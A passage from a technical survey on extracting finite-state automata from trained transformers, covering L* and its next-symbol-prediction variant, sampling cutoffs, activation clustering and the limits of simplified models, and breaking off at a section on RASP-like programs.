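A 30-state machine is too small to be a list of memorised strings. With two symbols, it has 60 transitions, each of which can lead to any of the 30 states, and each state can accept or reject. This gives 30^60 × 2^30 possible machines, or about 2^324, so one cannot store arbitrary labels for more than 324 strings. Training sets in this field often contain thousands of strings.

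A rule that works only up to a limit can produce about 30 states. Suppose a transformer recognises Parity by counting, but rejects every string with more than 29 ones. Its smallest DFA has one state for each count from 0 to 29 and a garbage state for anything higher, which makes 31 states instead of two. The transformer has learned a general method with a limited range, without memorising any particular string.

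The extra states may also come from rare mistakes, as in the experiments of Adriaensen and Maene. The same happens with recurrent networks, so the problem is not specific to transformers. Weiss and colleagues trained three networks of the same size on languages with ten-state DFAs and extracted machines with 11, 11 and 155 states. All three networks had at least 99.9% accuracy on a validation set of strings with up to 28 symbols, so it is unlikely that they had only memorised the training strings.

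The size of the extracted machine also depends on how the experimenter searches for counterexamples. For one TAYSIR network, Muškardin and colleagues obtained eight states with ordinary testing and ten with stronger testing, while Mayr and colleagues obtained nine. The eight-state and nine-state machines both made no errors on the competition's test set. Another network had learned a regular language with 99.8% accuracy. Muškardin and colleagues extracted a machine with 7,708 states and an error of 7.5% from it. Mayr and colleagues extracted a larger machine, with about 38,400 states, but its error was higher, at 8.4%.

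With a surrogate, the extra states could also come from the surrogate's mistakes. This is a particular concern where the DFA and the transformer disagree on a quarter of the test strings.

A more direct test of memorisation would compare the transformer's accuracy on its training strings with its accuracy on new strings of the same lengths. A transformer that had memorised its training strings would do much better on them. If the transformer did equally well on both sets and failed only on longer strings, the extra states would more likely reflect a rule that works only over a limited range of lengths.

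## Can a machine be extracted from a language model that has seen only valid strings?

L* can query a network about any string, but the answers reveal little about what the network has learned if its training included no strings of that kind. Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, which contains many examples of what to write and few of what to avoid. The equivalent for a regular language is a training set of only valid strings, those that belong to the language. A valid string never enters a garbage state, because no string that enters one can become valid. For Ones, every training string consists only of 1s, so the data doesn't show what should happen after a 0.

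Languages without a garbage state don't have this problem. In Parity, every string is a prefix of some valid string. A transformer with a causal mask trains on every prefix of its training strings, including prefixes that are not in the language.

### Machines without a garbage state

Adriaensen and Maene tested the effect on next-symbol prediction. They produced valid strings by walking at random through the target DFA without its garbage state, and otherwise trained the transformers as in their state-prediction experiment, three per language. They then extracted a Moore machine from each transformer, using L* with the guided search. The 2024 version of their paper reports these sizes:

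| Language | Garbage state in the target? | States in the target | States in the three extracted machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | yes | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| First | yes | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| D_1 | yes | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| D_2 | yes | 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Length modulo 2 | no | 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Length modulo 3 | no | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Parity | no | 2 | 2, timed out, 2 |

The machine for Ones has a single state, which always allows a 1 or the end of the string. The transformer should allow nothing after 110, but it still allows a 1 or the end. In the machine for First, a 0 at the beginning leaves the machine in its start state. The transformer therefore allows any continuation after 01, although no string in First begins with a 0.

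In the machine for D_1, the two remaining states are "outside the brackets" and "inside a bracket". A 1 outside or a 0 inside should lead to the garbage state, but in this machine both leave the state unchanged. The result is the machine for the grid language G_2, the walk on two squares. For D_2, the only four-state machine also lacks a garbage state, and Adriaensen and Maene describe its extra state as a duplicate of the last one.

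The missing transitions could have led to any state and still fit the training data. G_2 is probably the easiest choice for the transformer because its state depends only on the last symbol, and this rule gives the right answer on every valid string of D_1.

Extraction worked well for the three simplest languages but less well for D_2. On random strings of about 100 symbols, the F1 score for agreement between the extracted machine and the transformer was 0.988 for Ones, 1.000 for both First and D_1, and 0.712 for D_2.

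In the 2025 version of the paper, the table lists D_1 as recovered in 2 of 3 runs, but according to the text the garbage state is missing, and the test accuracy is 0.000. The "2 of 3" may be a count of states instead of runs, since the extracted machine has two states and the target has three.

### Why sequence accuracy hides the missing state

Earlier research on next-symbol prediction measured success by sequence accuracy, and transformers trained on valid strings do very well on it. Sequence accuracy is the share of strings that a transformer correctly accepts or rejects. The transformer accepts a string if it allows each symbol where it occurs and allows the string to end after the last one. It rejects the string if it disallows even one symbol, so its outputs after that symbol don't affect the score.

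The transformers trained on Ones reject 110 because they don't allow the 0. On random strings of about 100 symbols, Adriaensen and Maene measured a sequence accuracy of 1.000 for these models, but an F1 score of only 0.042 when they scored the labels at every position. The F1 score is low because few positions come before the garbage state. A random binary string begins with one 1 on average, so there are only about two such positions, including the start marker. The transformer allows a 1 or the end of the string at every position, which is right at those two and wrong at about a hundred others. This gives about 2% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of about 0.04. A baseline that allows everything scores 0.040.

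The F1 score can also mislead in the opposite direction. For Parity it was 0.928, although sequence accuracy was 0.492, no better than guessing. In Parity, 0 and 1 may always come next, and only the label for the end of the string varies. A baseline that allows all three is therefore always right about two of them and scores 0.933.

Sequence accuracy is a sensible measure for a model that only generates text, because such a model never has to continue from a symbol it would not have produced. But it is poor evidence that a transformer has learned the target machine. A model can get a perfect score whatever it does after the first forbidden symbol, so many different machines are consistent with that score.

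The labels of the extracted machines contain enough information to restore the missing garbage state. One can add this state and redirect to it every arrow whose symbol the current state does not allow. For Ones, First and D_1, this gives exactly the target DFA.

### What the labels add to valid strings

A language usually cannot be identified from valid strings alone. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2026) cites classical results by Gold showing that such identification is impossible for essentially any interesting collection of languages.

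*Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) illustrates the problem with two languages, Ones (`1*`) and the set of all binary strings. If the target is Ones and a learner wrongly guesses that every binary string is valid, no number of examples can contradict the guess, because every string in Ones is also a binary string. Revealing whether each prefix is valid would not help, because the prefixes are also in both languages, as ε, 1 and 11 are for the example 111.

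Next-symbol labels contradict it immediately. The continuation label φ(x, σ) is 1 if the symbol σ can follow the prefix x and 0 otherwise.

The empty string and its labels are enough to separate Ones from the set of all binary strings. The label φ(ε, 0) is 0 in Ones, because no valid string starts with a 0, but 1 in the set of all binary strings.

A label of 0 means that the symbol leads to the garbage state, so it rules out infinitely many strings at once. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) points out that these labels can contain information about strings outside the training data, whereas ordinary language modelling adds no such information. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) describe a wider line of theory in which annotations on the training strings give a learner extra power, in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*.

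Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade prove that the labels always suffice in principle. If a proposed DFA is wrong and the target language is not empty, some valid string has at least one label that the DFA gets wrong. To see why, take a string z on which the DFA and the target disagree. If z is valid, it is the required string. Otherwise, the DFA wrongly accepts z, and there are two possibilities:

- One can still complete z to a valid string. In that string, the DFA gives the wrong membership label to the prefix z.
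- The target is in its garbage state after z. In that case, go back to the last prefix before the garbage state and complete it to a valid string. The DFA wrongly allows the symbol that led to the garbage state.

The labels do not make learning easy in general. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) proves that learning DFAs from random labelled strings remains computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. The 2026 paper proves that membership queries alone cannot identify every DFA in polynomial time.

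### Reading the labels from a language model

An ordinary language model outputs probabilities, not labels. A softmax gives every symbol a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, the model can generate any string. In practice, software often applies a cutoff that removes unlikely symbols at each step. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines three common ones:

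- Top-k keeps the k most likely symbols.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of symbols whose total probability exceeds p.
- Min-p keeps every symbol that is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the most likely one.

For example, if the min-p fraction is 0.05 and the most likely symbol has probability 0.6, the cutoff removes every symbol with probability below 0.03.

The symbols that remain after the cutoff give the continuation labels, and whether the end marker remains gives the membership label. A string is in the truncated support, the set of strings the model can generate under the cutoff, if each of its symbols remains at its position and the end marker remains after the last one. Bhattamishra and colleagues extract a DFA for this set. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, instead learn automata that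 include probabilities.

This definition also handles the missing garbage state. To answer a membership query, the program checks every symbol in the string, as sequence accuracy does, instead of reading only the label at the last position. Suppose a model trained on D_1 behaves like G_2. After 011 it allows the string to end, so going by the last label alone would wrongly count 011 as valid. But the model does not allow a 1 after 01, so the membership query correctly returns "no".

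### Turning a wrong label into a counterexample

The extended algorithm, L*_nsp, is named for next-symbol prediction. It first samples strings from the model and records all their labels. It then builds a DFA from membership queries, as in standard L*, and compares the DFA's labels with those in the sample. If a membership label differs, the prefix is an ordinary counterexample, but if a continuation label differs, the algorithm has to construct a counterexample.

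One kind of error occurs when the DFA allows a symbol that the model forbids. The program then searches the DFA for the shortest way to reach an accepting state after that symbol. The DFA accepts the resulting string, but the model rejects it. This happens with the two-state machine that L* first proposes for D_1. If the model has learned D_1, its labels for the empty prefix allow a 0 or the end, but not a 1. The DFA allows a 1, and the shortest continuation it accepts gives the string 11. This is the counterexample that standard L* needs from its teacher.

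The opposite error is a DFA that forbids a symbol the model allows. The DFA has no path from that symbol to an accepting state, so the program has the model continue the string until it may end. The model accepts the completed string and the DFA rejects it. For example, if L* tries the symbol 0 first on Tomita 2, `(10)*`, its first machine accepts only the empty string and sends everything else to a garbage state. The model allows a 1 at the start and can continue it to a string such as 10, which the DFA rejects.

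Standard L* can use either counterexample to add a state. The process ends when the DFA reproduces every label in the sample. If the truncated support is regular, the DFA never has more states than the smallest DFA for that set. With a large enough sample, it is also very likely to give all the right labels on most strings that the model generates. The model therefore supplies the test distribution, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a mix of valid and invalid strings. But the guarantee is weak for strings that the model rarely or never generates.

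### Results on eleven languages

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the method on Tomita 2 to 7, Parity and four bounded bracket languages with several types of bracket. In the bracket languages, the state must record which brackets are open and in what order. With n types of bracket and maximum depth k, the DFA has 1 + n + n² + … + n^k states, plus a garbage state. The largest DFA, for four types and depth three, has 86 states.

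The transformers had eight layers and a width of 512. They learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of valid strings, without continuation labels. The extraction used a min-p fraction of 0.05. The table shows the average number of states found over ten trials.

| Language | States in the target | Sample of 10 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
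| Tomita 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brackets, 2 types, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Brackets, 2 types, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32 | 32 |
| Brackets, 3 types, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41 | 41 |
| Brackets, 4 types, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86 |
| Parity, imperfect model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18.3 |

About 100 strings were enough to recover the bracket machines, apart from an occasional missing state in the largest. Most of the new states in these languages came from symbols that the DFA had wrongly forbidden, which accounted for 83% of the additions in the smallest bracket language and 99% in the largest. For Parity and Tomita 5, only the membership labels helped, because their DFAs have no garbage state and so always allow every symbol.

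The researchers also gave standard L* samples with only a yes-or-no label for each string. It failed to recover the three bracket languages tested even with 1,000 strings, whereas L*_nsp needed about 10 for the smallest and about 100 for the other two. About 99.5% of the sampled strings were valid, so standard L* had very few examples of strings to reject. The comparison shows that L*_nsp's additional labels are useful when invalid strings are rare, but not that standard L* would fail with a better search for counterexamples. Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that their algorithm is better in general.

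### Finding a model's errors

All 1,000 strings generated from the Parity model were valid, which made it look well trained, but valid strings can still have wrong labels. For example, the model may allow a string to end after a prefix with an even number of ones, even if the sampled string continued past that point. L*_nsp built a 26-state DFA from such disagreements in ten seconds.

To find errors, Bhattamishra and colleagues combined the extracted DFA and the target DFA into a machine that accepts a string if exactly one of the two accepts it. A breadth-first search then lists these strings, shortest first. For Parity, this gave 1,000 suspected errors in 16 seconds. They checked each one against the model, and 987 were real errors. One was a valid string, a single 1 followed by a long run of zeros, that the model could not generate under the cutoff. Sampling cannot reveal this kind of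 error, because the missing string never appears in the samples.

The results depended heavily on the sample size. With 10 or 100 strings, every trial returned the correct two-state machine for Parity, even though the model was imperfect. With 1,000 strings, the reported averages imply that 3 of the 10 trials still found no disagreement. A small, correct-looking machine can therefore mean that the sample was too small to expose the model's errors.

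Imperfect models of other languages gave similar results. A model trained on two types of brackets with depth two yielded a DFA that had 189 states instead of 8 and accepted some strings ending in an unmatched closing bracket. A Tomita 5 model yielded 28 states instead of 4. Longer training removed the errors found for these languages, but not those for Parity. Because L*_nsp queried the models directly, the extra states reflect the models' behaviour.

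### Prompted language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues also applied the method to two general-purpose language models from Meta, with one billion and seven billion parameters. These models process text byte by byte, so each 0, 1 or bracket is a single symbol. The prompt described a language and gave examples. The researchers restricted the model's output to the language's symbols and a line break, which marked the end of a string. They extracted each DFA from 100 strings with top-p set to 0.9, then tested it on 1,000 new strings from the same model. A string counted as correct only if every label was right.

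| Language | States extracted (1B, 7B) | Accuracy of the extracted DFA (1B, 7B) | Accuracy of the target DFA (1B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 | 10, 3 | 100.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 100.0% |
| Tomita 4 | 7, 35 | 99.5%, 99.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Tomita 7 | 61, 128 | 99.8%, 96.4% | 72.1%, 76.6% |
| Parity | 31, 39 | 99.2%, 98.1% | 0.0%, 2.7% |
| D_4 | 53, 99 | 94.0%, 97.8% | 22.9%, 73.3% |

The extracted machines predict the models' labels much better than the target machines do, except for the larger model on Tomita 2, which it handled perfectly. The target's accuracy can be 0.0% even when the model is wrong about few strings. For Tomita 2, the DFA extracted from the smaller model differed from the target on only two strings. The two machines probably disagree about a label at or near the start, which would give the target at least one wrong label in every test string.

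The extracted machines showed that the two models made different kinds of mistakes. The smaller model tended to allow invalid strings. For D_4, it sometimes left brackets open or nested them more than four deep. The larger model more often excluded valid strings, such as 00000 in Tomita 7. Only 83% to 85% of the predicted errors for D_4 were real, a lower share than for the other languages. Most of the sampled strings had fewer than 20 symbols, while many of the predicted errors were longer.

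### How the cutoff changes the machine

The extracted DFA describes the model's behavior at a particular top-p cutoff. For Tomita 2, raising top-p from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of error strings found for the smaller Meta model from two to more than 500.

In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) show how extreme this effect can be. They asked four Qwen3 models for a real number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation and used L* to learn which correctly formatted numbers each model could generate. A nine-state DFA defined the format. Without a cutoff, a model can generate every correctly formatted number, so the target of L* is the format itself. One run with a strict random test recovered the nine-state DFA, but that DFA contains no information specific to the model.

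With the recommended sampling settings for one of the models, L* returned a machine that rejects everything. The cutoff usually removed the end marker, and the researchers obtained fewer than 100 different outputs. The random test strings included none of them, so L* found no counterexample to the empty language. Starting from strings generated by the model, as L*_nsp does, would probably have avoided this mistake.

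### Limits of the method

The number of membership queries can grow in proportion to the number of states, the number of test suffixes and the size of the alphabet. A table with 1,000 states, 1,000 suffixes and two symbols has about two million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same table would have about 50 billion, and filling in each entry generally requires running the model.

Extracting a DFA from a poorly trained model is especially difficult. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the DFAs of such models typically have thousands of states, and that extraction sometimes failed to finish within a day. When they prompted the Meta models with a language of two bracket types and depth four, the program found more than 1,000 states without reaching a DFA that fitted the sample. An intermediate machine with about 384 states was right on only about 64% of the test strings.

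Most large language models also read tokens that can contain several characters, and the same text can often be split into tokens in different ways. The model may allow one token sequence for a text and forbid another, so a DFA over tokens does not directly define a set of texts. The truncated support may also not be regular, and then the guarantees no longer apply. Finally, the program could fail to finish completing a string if the cutoff always removes the end marker, although this did not happen in the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

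## Do prefixes that reach the same state have similar activations, and can clustering recover the states?

L* groups prefixes by the labels a network gives to their continuations. The older approach, which Giles and colleagues used on recurrent networks, groups them by their activations. If prefixes that reach the same state produce nearby vectors, each cluster of vectors can serve as a state. (The guided search inside L* also divides activation space, but only to look for counterexamples.)

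In one-layer transformers that have learned a simple language well, prefixes that reach the same state have similar activations. This is not enough for clustering to recover the states, because different states can have similar activations too. A transformer's next activation also depends on more than its current one.

### From activations to a machine

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, describe a recent version of the clustering procedure for recurrent networks. Adapted to a transformer, it has five steps:

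1. **Collect activations.** Run the transformer on many strings and record the vector at the last symbol of each prefix. With a causal mask, one pass over a string gives the vectors for all its prefixes. The experimenter has to choose a layer. The final activation determines the current label, while lower layers may hold information that only later positions use.
2. **Cluster the vectors.** The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes.
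3. **Find the transitions.** For each prefix w in a cluster and each symbol σ, run the transformer on the whole string wσ and record which cluster the new vector falls in.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** Prefixes in the same cluster may lead to different clusters after the same symbol. Ginn and colleagues ignore destinations that occur too rarely. If several common ones remain, they train a classifier to split the cluster. A split can create new conflicts in the clusters that lead to it, so they check those again.
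5. **Minimise.** Give each cluster the label that the network outputs for its members, then merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm.

Other methods for recurrent networks differ mainly in the second step. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) links hidden vectors within ε of each other and treats each connected group as a state. If the transitions conflict, it halves ε and starts again. Merrill and Tsilivis merge two prefixes if the network gives them the same label and their hidden vectors have a high enough cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also merges states by a similarity score.

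### Conflicts that no split can remove

In a recurrent network, two prefixes with the same hidden vector cannot conflict, so splitting the clusters finely enough removes every conflict among the collected strings. Ginn and colleagues chose the simplest recurrent network partly because its next state depends on the past only through the current state.

In a transformer, two prefixes can have the same final activation but different ones after the same next symbol is added to both. For example, suppose a transformer recognises Parity by counting but outputs "odd" for every string with four or more ones, and its final activation encodes only the label. All the "even" prefixes then share one vector and all the "odd" prefixes share another, so clustering gives two clusters.

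| Prefix | Its cluster | Cluster after adding 0 | Cluster after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | even | even | odd |
| 11 | even | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | odd | even |
| 10 | odd | odd | even |
| 111 | odd | odd | odd |

Adding a 1 to 1 or 10 leads from the "odd" cluster to "even", but adding a 1 to 111 leads back to "odd". No boundary can separate 111 from 1 and 10, because all three have identical vectors. If the program uses the majority transition, it returns the correct two-state machine for Parity and discards the only sign that the transformer has not learned Parity. The smallest DFA that matches this transformer has four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more ones. L* could find them, because its table can record that 1 and 111 get different labels after another 1.

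Clustering a lower layer might help, since the network must have the count of 1s somewhere, but distances there can be misleading. For example, the averaging head of the idealised Parity transformer described earlier outputs the share of positions that hold the start marker and the share that hold a 1. It outputs (0.5, 0.5) for the prefix 1, (0.01, 0.01) for 1 followed by 98 zeros, and (0.01, 0.03) for 111 followed by 96 zeros. The first two prefixes have the same count but are 0.69 apart, while the two long prefixes have different counts but are only 0.02 apart. Dividing the second share by the first gives the exact count in every case, but k-means groups points by distance.

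### Where one-layer transformers put their states

In the 2024 version of their paper, Adriaensen and Maene directly tested whether prefixes that reach the same state have similar activations. For each language, they took the state-prediction transformer that generalised best and examined the directions of its final activations, which all have the same length.

They first calculated an output direction for each state, the direction in which the probability of that state's label is highest. If A and b are the weights and offsets of the output layer, the output direction for state i is the vector t of length √d that maximises

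softmax(At + b)_i

With two states, the output directions are exactly opposite, so they lie on one line. With three, they lie in a plane and point well away from each other. The part of an activation outside this line or plane doesn't affect which label the model predicts. But the activation's total length is fixed, so a larger part outside leaves a smaller part inside, which makes the prediction less confident.

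To get many prefixes that reach the same state, "Extracting Finite-State Machines from Transformers" took the shortest prefix that reaches each state and added returning suffixes, which are strings that lead from a state back to itself. In Parity, for example, 0 and 11 both lead from "odd" back to "odd". The suffixes increased in length, up to 100 symbols for Ones. The paper then compared each activation with the average direction for that state.

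| Language | Average cosine similarity to the state's own average |
|---|---|
| Ones | 0.960 for strings of ones, 0.990 for the garbage state |
| First | above 0.999 for both states that a string can return to |
| G_2, two squares | above 0.999 for both states |
| G_3, three squares | 0.960 to 0.980 |
| D_1 | 0.774 outside the brackets, 0.845 inside, 0.992 for the garbage state |
| D_2 | 0.890 to 0.911 for the three depths, 0.991 for the garbage state |
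| Length modulo 2 and 3 | a common direction only at lengths seen in training |
| Parity | no common direction |

For the first four languages, each state has its own activation direction, and activations for the same state remain similar as the strings get longer. For Length modulo 2 and 3, the activations lose their common direction soon after the strings exceed the training length of 32. In Parity, the activations of long strings are almost at right angles to the line between the two output directions, so they no longer distinguish the states.

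The results for D_1 show how much the choice of strings matters. The activations for "outside" and "inside" point in the correct direction up to a length of about ten, then turn towards the output direction of the garbage state. The transformer still labels random strings of 100 symbols perfectly, because almost all of them are in the garbage state. Of the 1,024 binary strings with ten symbols, only 0101010101 avoids it. Clustering the activations of long random strings would therefore produce one large cluster and very little else. Adding long valid strings would not help much, since the transformer misclassifies those as garbage.

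A high average can also hide mistakes. In Ones, the returning suffixes for the garbage state were random, so most of them contained more zeros, which made the state easier to recognise. When a string has a single 0 followed only by ones, the same transformer labels the state wrongly from position 54 onwards.

### Different states that point almost the same way

The cosine similarities in the table measure only how close each state's activations are to their average. Clustering can recover the states only if the averages of different states are also far enough apart, and for some languages they are not.

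In First, the average directions of the three states are very similar, even though the output directions are not. Adriaensen and Maene projected the averages onto the plane of the output directions and found them roughly evenly spaced there. Each average has a positive component along its own output direction and a smaller or negative one along the other two, so the transformer outputs the right labels. But these components are small compared with the component all three averages share.

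Adriaensen and Maene explain this with a 2020 theorem by Hahn. Changing one symbol in a string of n symbols changes the final activation of a transformer with soft attention by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. In the language First, the first symbol alone decides the state, so two long strings that differ only in that symbol must have similar activations even though they reach different states. On a 0 followed by ones, the transformer confuses the two states from position 132 onward.

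Activations can be very similar even when they produce different outputs, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each activation has length 4 and three states share everything except a component of length 0.5 in the output plane, which points in three directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine similarity between any two of the states is 0.977, so a method that merges everything above 0.95 would treat them as one state. If the output layer's weight vectors have length 10 and point in the same three directions, the right label gets a score of 5 and each wrong label gets −2.5. After the softmax, the right label has a probability of 99.9%.

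Merrill and Tsilivis's justification for their threshold does not carry over to transformers. They assume that training pushes every coordinate of a recurrent network's hidden vector close to −1 or 1. Two different vectors of this kind then differ in at least one coordinate, which limits their cosine similarity to about 0.98 in a network with 100 neurons, the size they use. Vectors with a higher similarity must therefore represent the same state, but transformer activations are not guaranteed to have such a gap.

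Clustering might still work on First. Adriaensen and Maene did not run a clustering algorithm, and activations within each state are so similar that k-means with three clusters might separate the states even if the gap between them is small. A fixed similarity threshold would be riskier, as would a sample in which the shared component varies with length.

Projecting the activations onto the output plane before clustering could reduce the problem, but it keeps only the distinctions that the labels already make. In state prediction, the labels name the states, so clustering adds nothing. In membership prediction, the output plane is only a line, and clustering may not separate states that share a label.

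### How many clusters?

One cluster per state seems the natural choice for k, but it is usually too few. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 1,350 recurrent networks trained on 59 regular languages. They measured the ambiguity of a cluster by its entropy:

−Σ_q p_q log_|Q| p_q

Here p_q is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state q of the target machine. The ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state, and 1 if they are spread evenly over all |Q| states. K-means achieved low ambiguity only with at least four times as many clusters as states. With eight times as many, all the clusters were unambiguous in 58% of the networks.

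The networks apparently often represent one state by several groups of vectors. In a network that the researchers built by hand to follow a DFA, for example, each group corresponds to a transition, so a state that two symbols can lead to has two groups. If every group is unambiguous, the duplicates don't affect the final machine, because minimisation merges them. The machines extracted from the networks reduced to the correct ones in these cases.

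Low ambiguity is meaningless when there are far more clusters than necessary, since a cluster with one vector can never be ambiguous. Mean shift, another clustering algorithm, had the best ambiguity scores but sometimes found about 1,500 clusters among 2,500 vectors. Small clusters can also leave the extracted machine without some transitions, because the sample may not include every symbol after every cluster.

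Position can also affect a transformer's activations. If the activations for one state shift gradually as strings get longer, k-means may put short and long prefixes in different clusters. The extracted machine then passes through several states while the target machine stays in one. Minimisation can merge these states if their labels and later transitions agree. But if the transformer's label eventually changes, as in D_1, the extra states reflect a real limit on the lengths it can handle. Clustering short and long prefixes separately and comparing the centres would help distinguish these cases.

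### Looking for states that are already known

Finding states is easier if the experimenter already knows the target machine and can train a classifier on prefixes labeled with the states they reach. In the study by Muškardin and colleagues, logistic regression separated the states perfectly in 91% of the recurrent networks, compared with 58% for k-means. A classifier can use a direction in which the vectors vary only slightly, as long as it separates the states. K-means doesn't use labels, so larger variations in other directions can outweigh the one that separates the states.

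Evidence from transformers mostly comes from this supervised approach. Adriaensen and Maene's returning suffixes require a machine that already describes the transformer, and Zhang and Li averaged activations over classes they had worked out beforehand. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages, then trained a linear classifier to predict the DFA's state from the outputs of all the attention and feedforward layers at the last position.

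For the two languages whose machines never return to a state they have left, the transformers predicted the next symbol perfectly and the classifier separated all the states. For the third language, whose machine does return to earlier states, the best transformer reached 98.3% accuracy. Its activations for different states were mixed together, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them completely. If a classifier trained on the correct state labels fails, clustering the same vectors will not recover the states either, and clustering could fail even where the classifier succeeds.

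Clustering should work much better on transformers that write down their states. In the chain-of-thought models of Zhang and colleagues, about 15.5% of the neurons in the last feedforward layer were each active on exactly the combinations of previous state and symbol that lead to one particular state. Conflicts should also be rare in such transformers, because the previous state is part of the text.

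### Clustering the activations of ordinary transformers

Very little published work turns clusters of ordinary transformer activations into a finite-state machine. Recent clustering methods, including those of Ginn and colleagues and *Differentiable Exact Learning*, use recurrent networks. The closest work on transformers is *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), which uses hidden Markov models instead of regular languages, so the target is a table of probabilities for moving between hidden states.

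X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from processes with four hidden states and six symbols. In the "easy" setting, the symbols reveal a lot about the hidden state, and in the "hard" setting they reveal very little. All the transformers predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. X then divided their activations into four clusters with k-means, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. The table shows how far the resulting transition probabilities were from the true ones, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

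| Setting | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easy setting, clustering recovered the transitions fairly well, but it did almost as well on an untrained transformer. An untrained transformer's activations still depend on the symbols it reads, which is probably enough when each symbol nearly identifies the hidden state. Training made a clear difference only in the medium setting. In the hard setting, the clusters were no better than random states, even though the transformer's predictions were nearly optimal.

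X also tested whether the clusters matter for the output by replacing one activation with another. In the easy setting, a replacement from the same cluster changed the output distribution by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.236 for one from a different cluster. In the hard setting, the changes were 0.001 and 0.003. The activations seem to come from the last layer, where they cannot affect later positions, so the test covers only the prediction at the same position.

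X made clustering easier than it would be in practice by setting the number of clusters to the true number of states and using the known states to name them. Its transition counts also leave out which symbol was read, so they give a Markov chain instead of a DFA. Two of its checks would still be useful for regular languages. One compares the results with an untrained network, and the other tests whether the previous cluster helps predict the next one once the current cluster is known. If the clusters are the states of a DFA, the previous cluster should add nothing once the current cluster and the next symbol are known. In X's easy setting, the current cluster improved the prediction of the next one by 0.104 nats, and the previous cluster added another 0.011.

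Dictionary learning, another way to look for states, describes each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large learned set. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues used it on a small language model trained on ordinary text and found features that worked together somewhat like a state machine. One feature makes certain tokens more likely, and those tokens, once generated, activate another feature. Adriaensen and Maene cite this as a reason to study state machines in transformers. X tried a form of dictionary learning before clustering, but it did not improve the recovered transitions in any of the three settings.

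### Clusters that fit only familiar strings

Clusters depend on the strings used to find them, so a simplified model can match a transformer on familiar kinds of strings but not on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two-layer transformers trained on balanced brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer used that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

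The researchers clustered the second layer's keys and queries rather than the final activations. These vectors are closer to a state that the network carries forward, because later positions use the keys. But with 20 types of bracket, nesting depth is only part of the DFA's state.

The researchers ran k-means on the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, replaced each key and query with its nearest cluster centre, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's. In an example with 16 clusters each for keys and queries, most clusters corresponded to one depth, but some mixed depths that differed by two. In a second simplification, they kept only the directions in which the vectors vary most. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all the original predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training.

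Both simplifications were less accurate on unfamiliar patterns and deeper nesting. The original transformer handled the unfamiliar patterns almost perfectly and was right about 75% of the time on the deeper strings, so the simplified models understated its ability. The researchers suggest that the simplifications keep the most prominent features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose weaker ones that the transformer needs for unfamiliar strings. The clusters also had a more basic limitation, because all their centres came from strings with a depth of at most ten.

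A simplification can also make a transformer look more accurate than it is. When Friedman and colleagues gave all the second layer's attention to the highest-scoring position, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested strings. Resolving conflicts between clusters by majority vote can have the same effect, as in the Parity example. Good agreement on strings like those used for clustering doesn't rule out either error, so the test strings should include longer strings and patterns missing from the clustering sample.

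## Can a trained transformer be rewritten as a short RASP-like program?

L* and clustering both describe a transformer as a machine that moves from state to state, although the network does not work that way. Describing it in terms of attention and feedforward layers might fit better. RASP is a programming language whose operations are based on those layers, and researchers can now translate some small, ordinary transformers into RASP-like programs of only a few lines.

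### A language with the operations of a transformer

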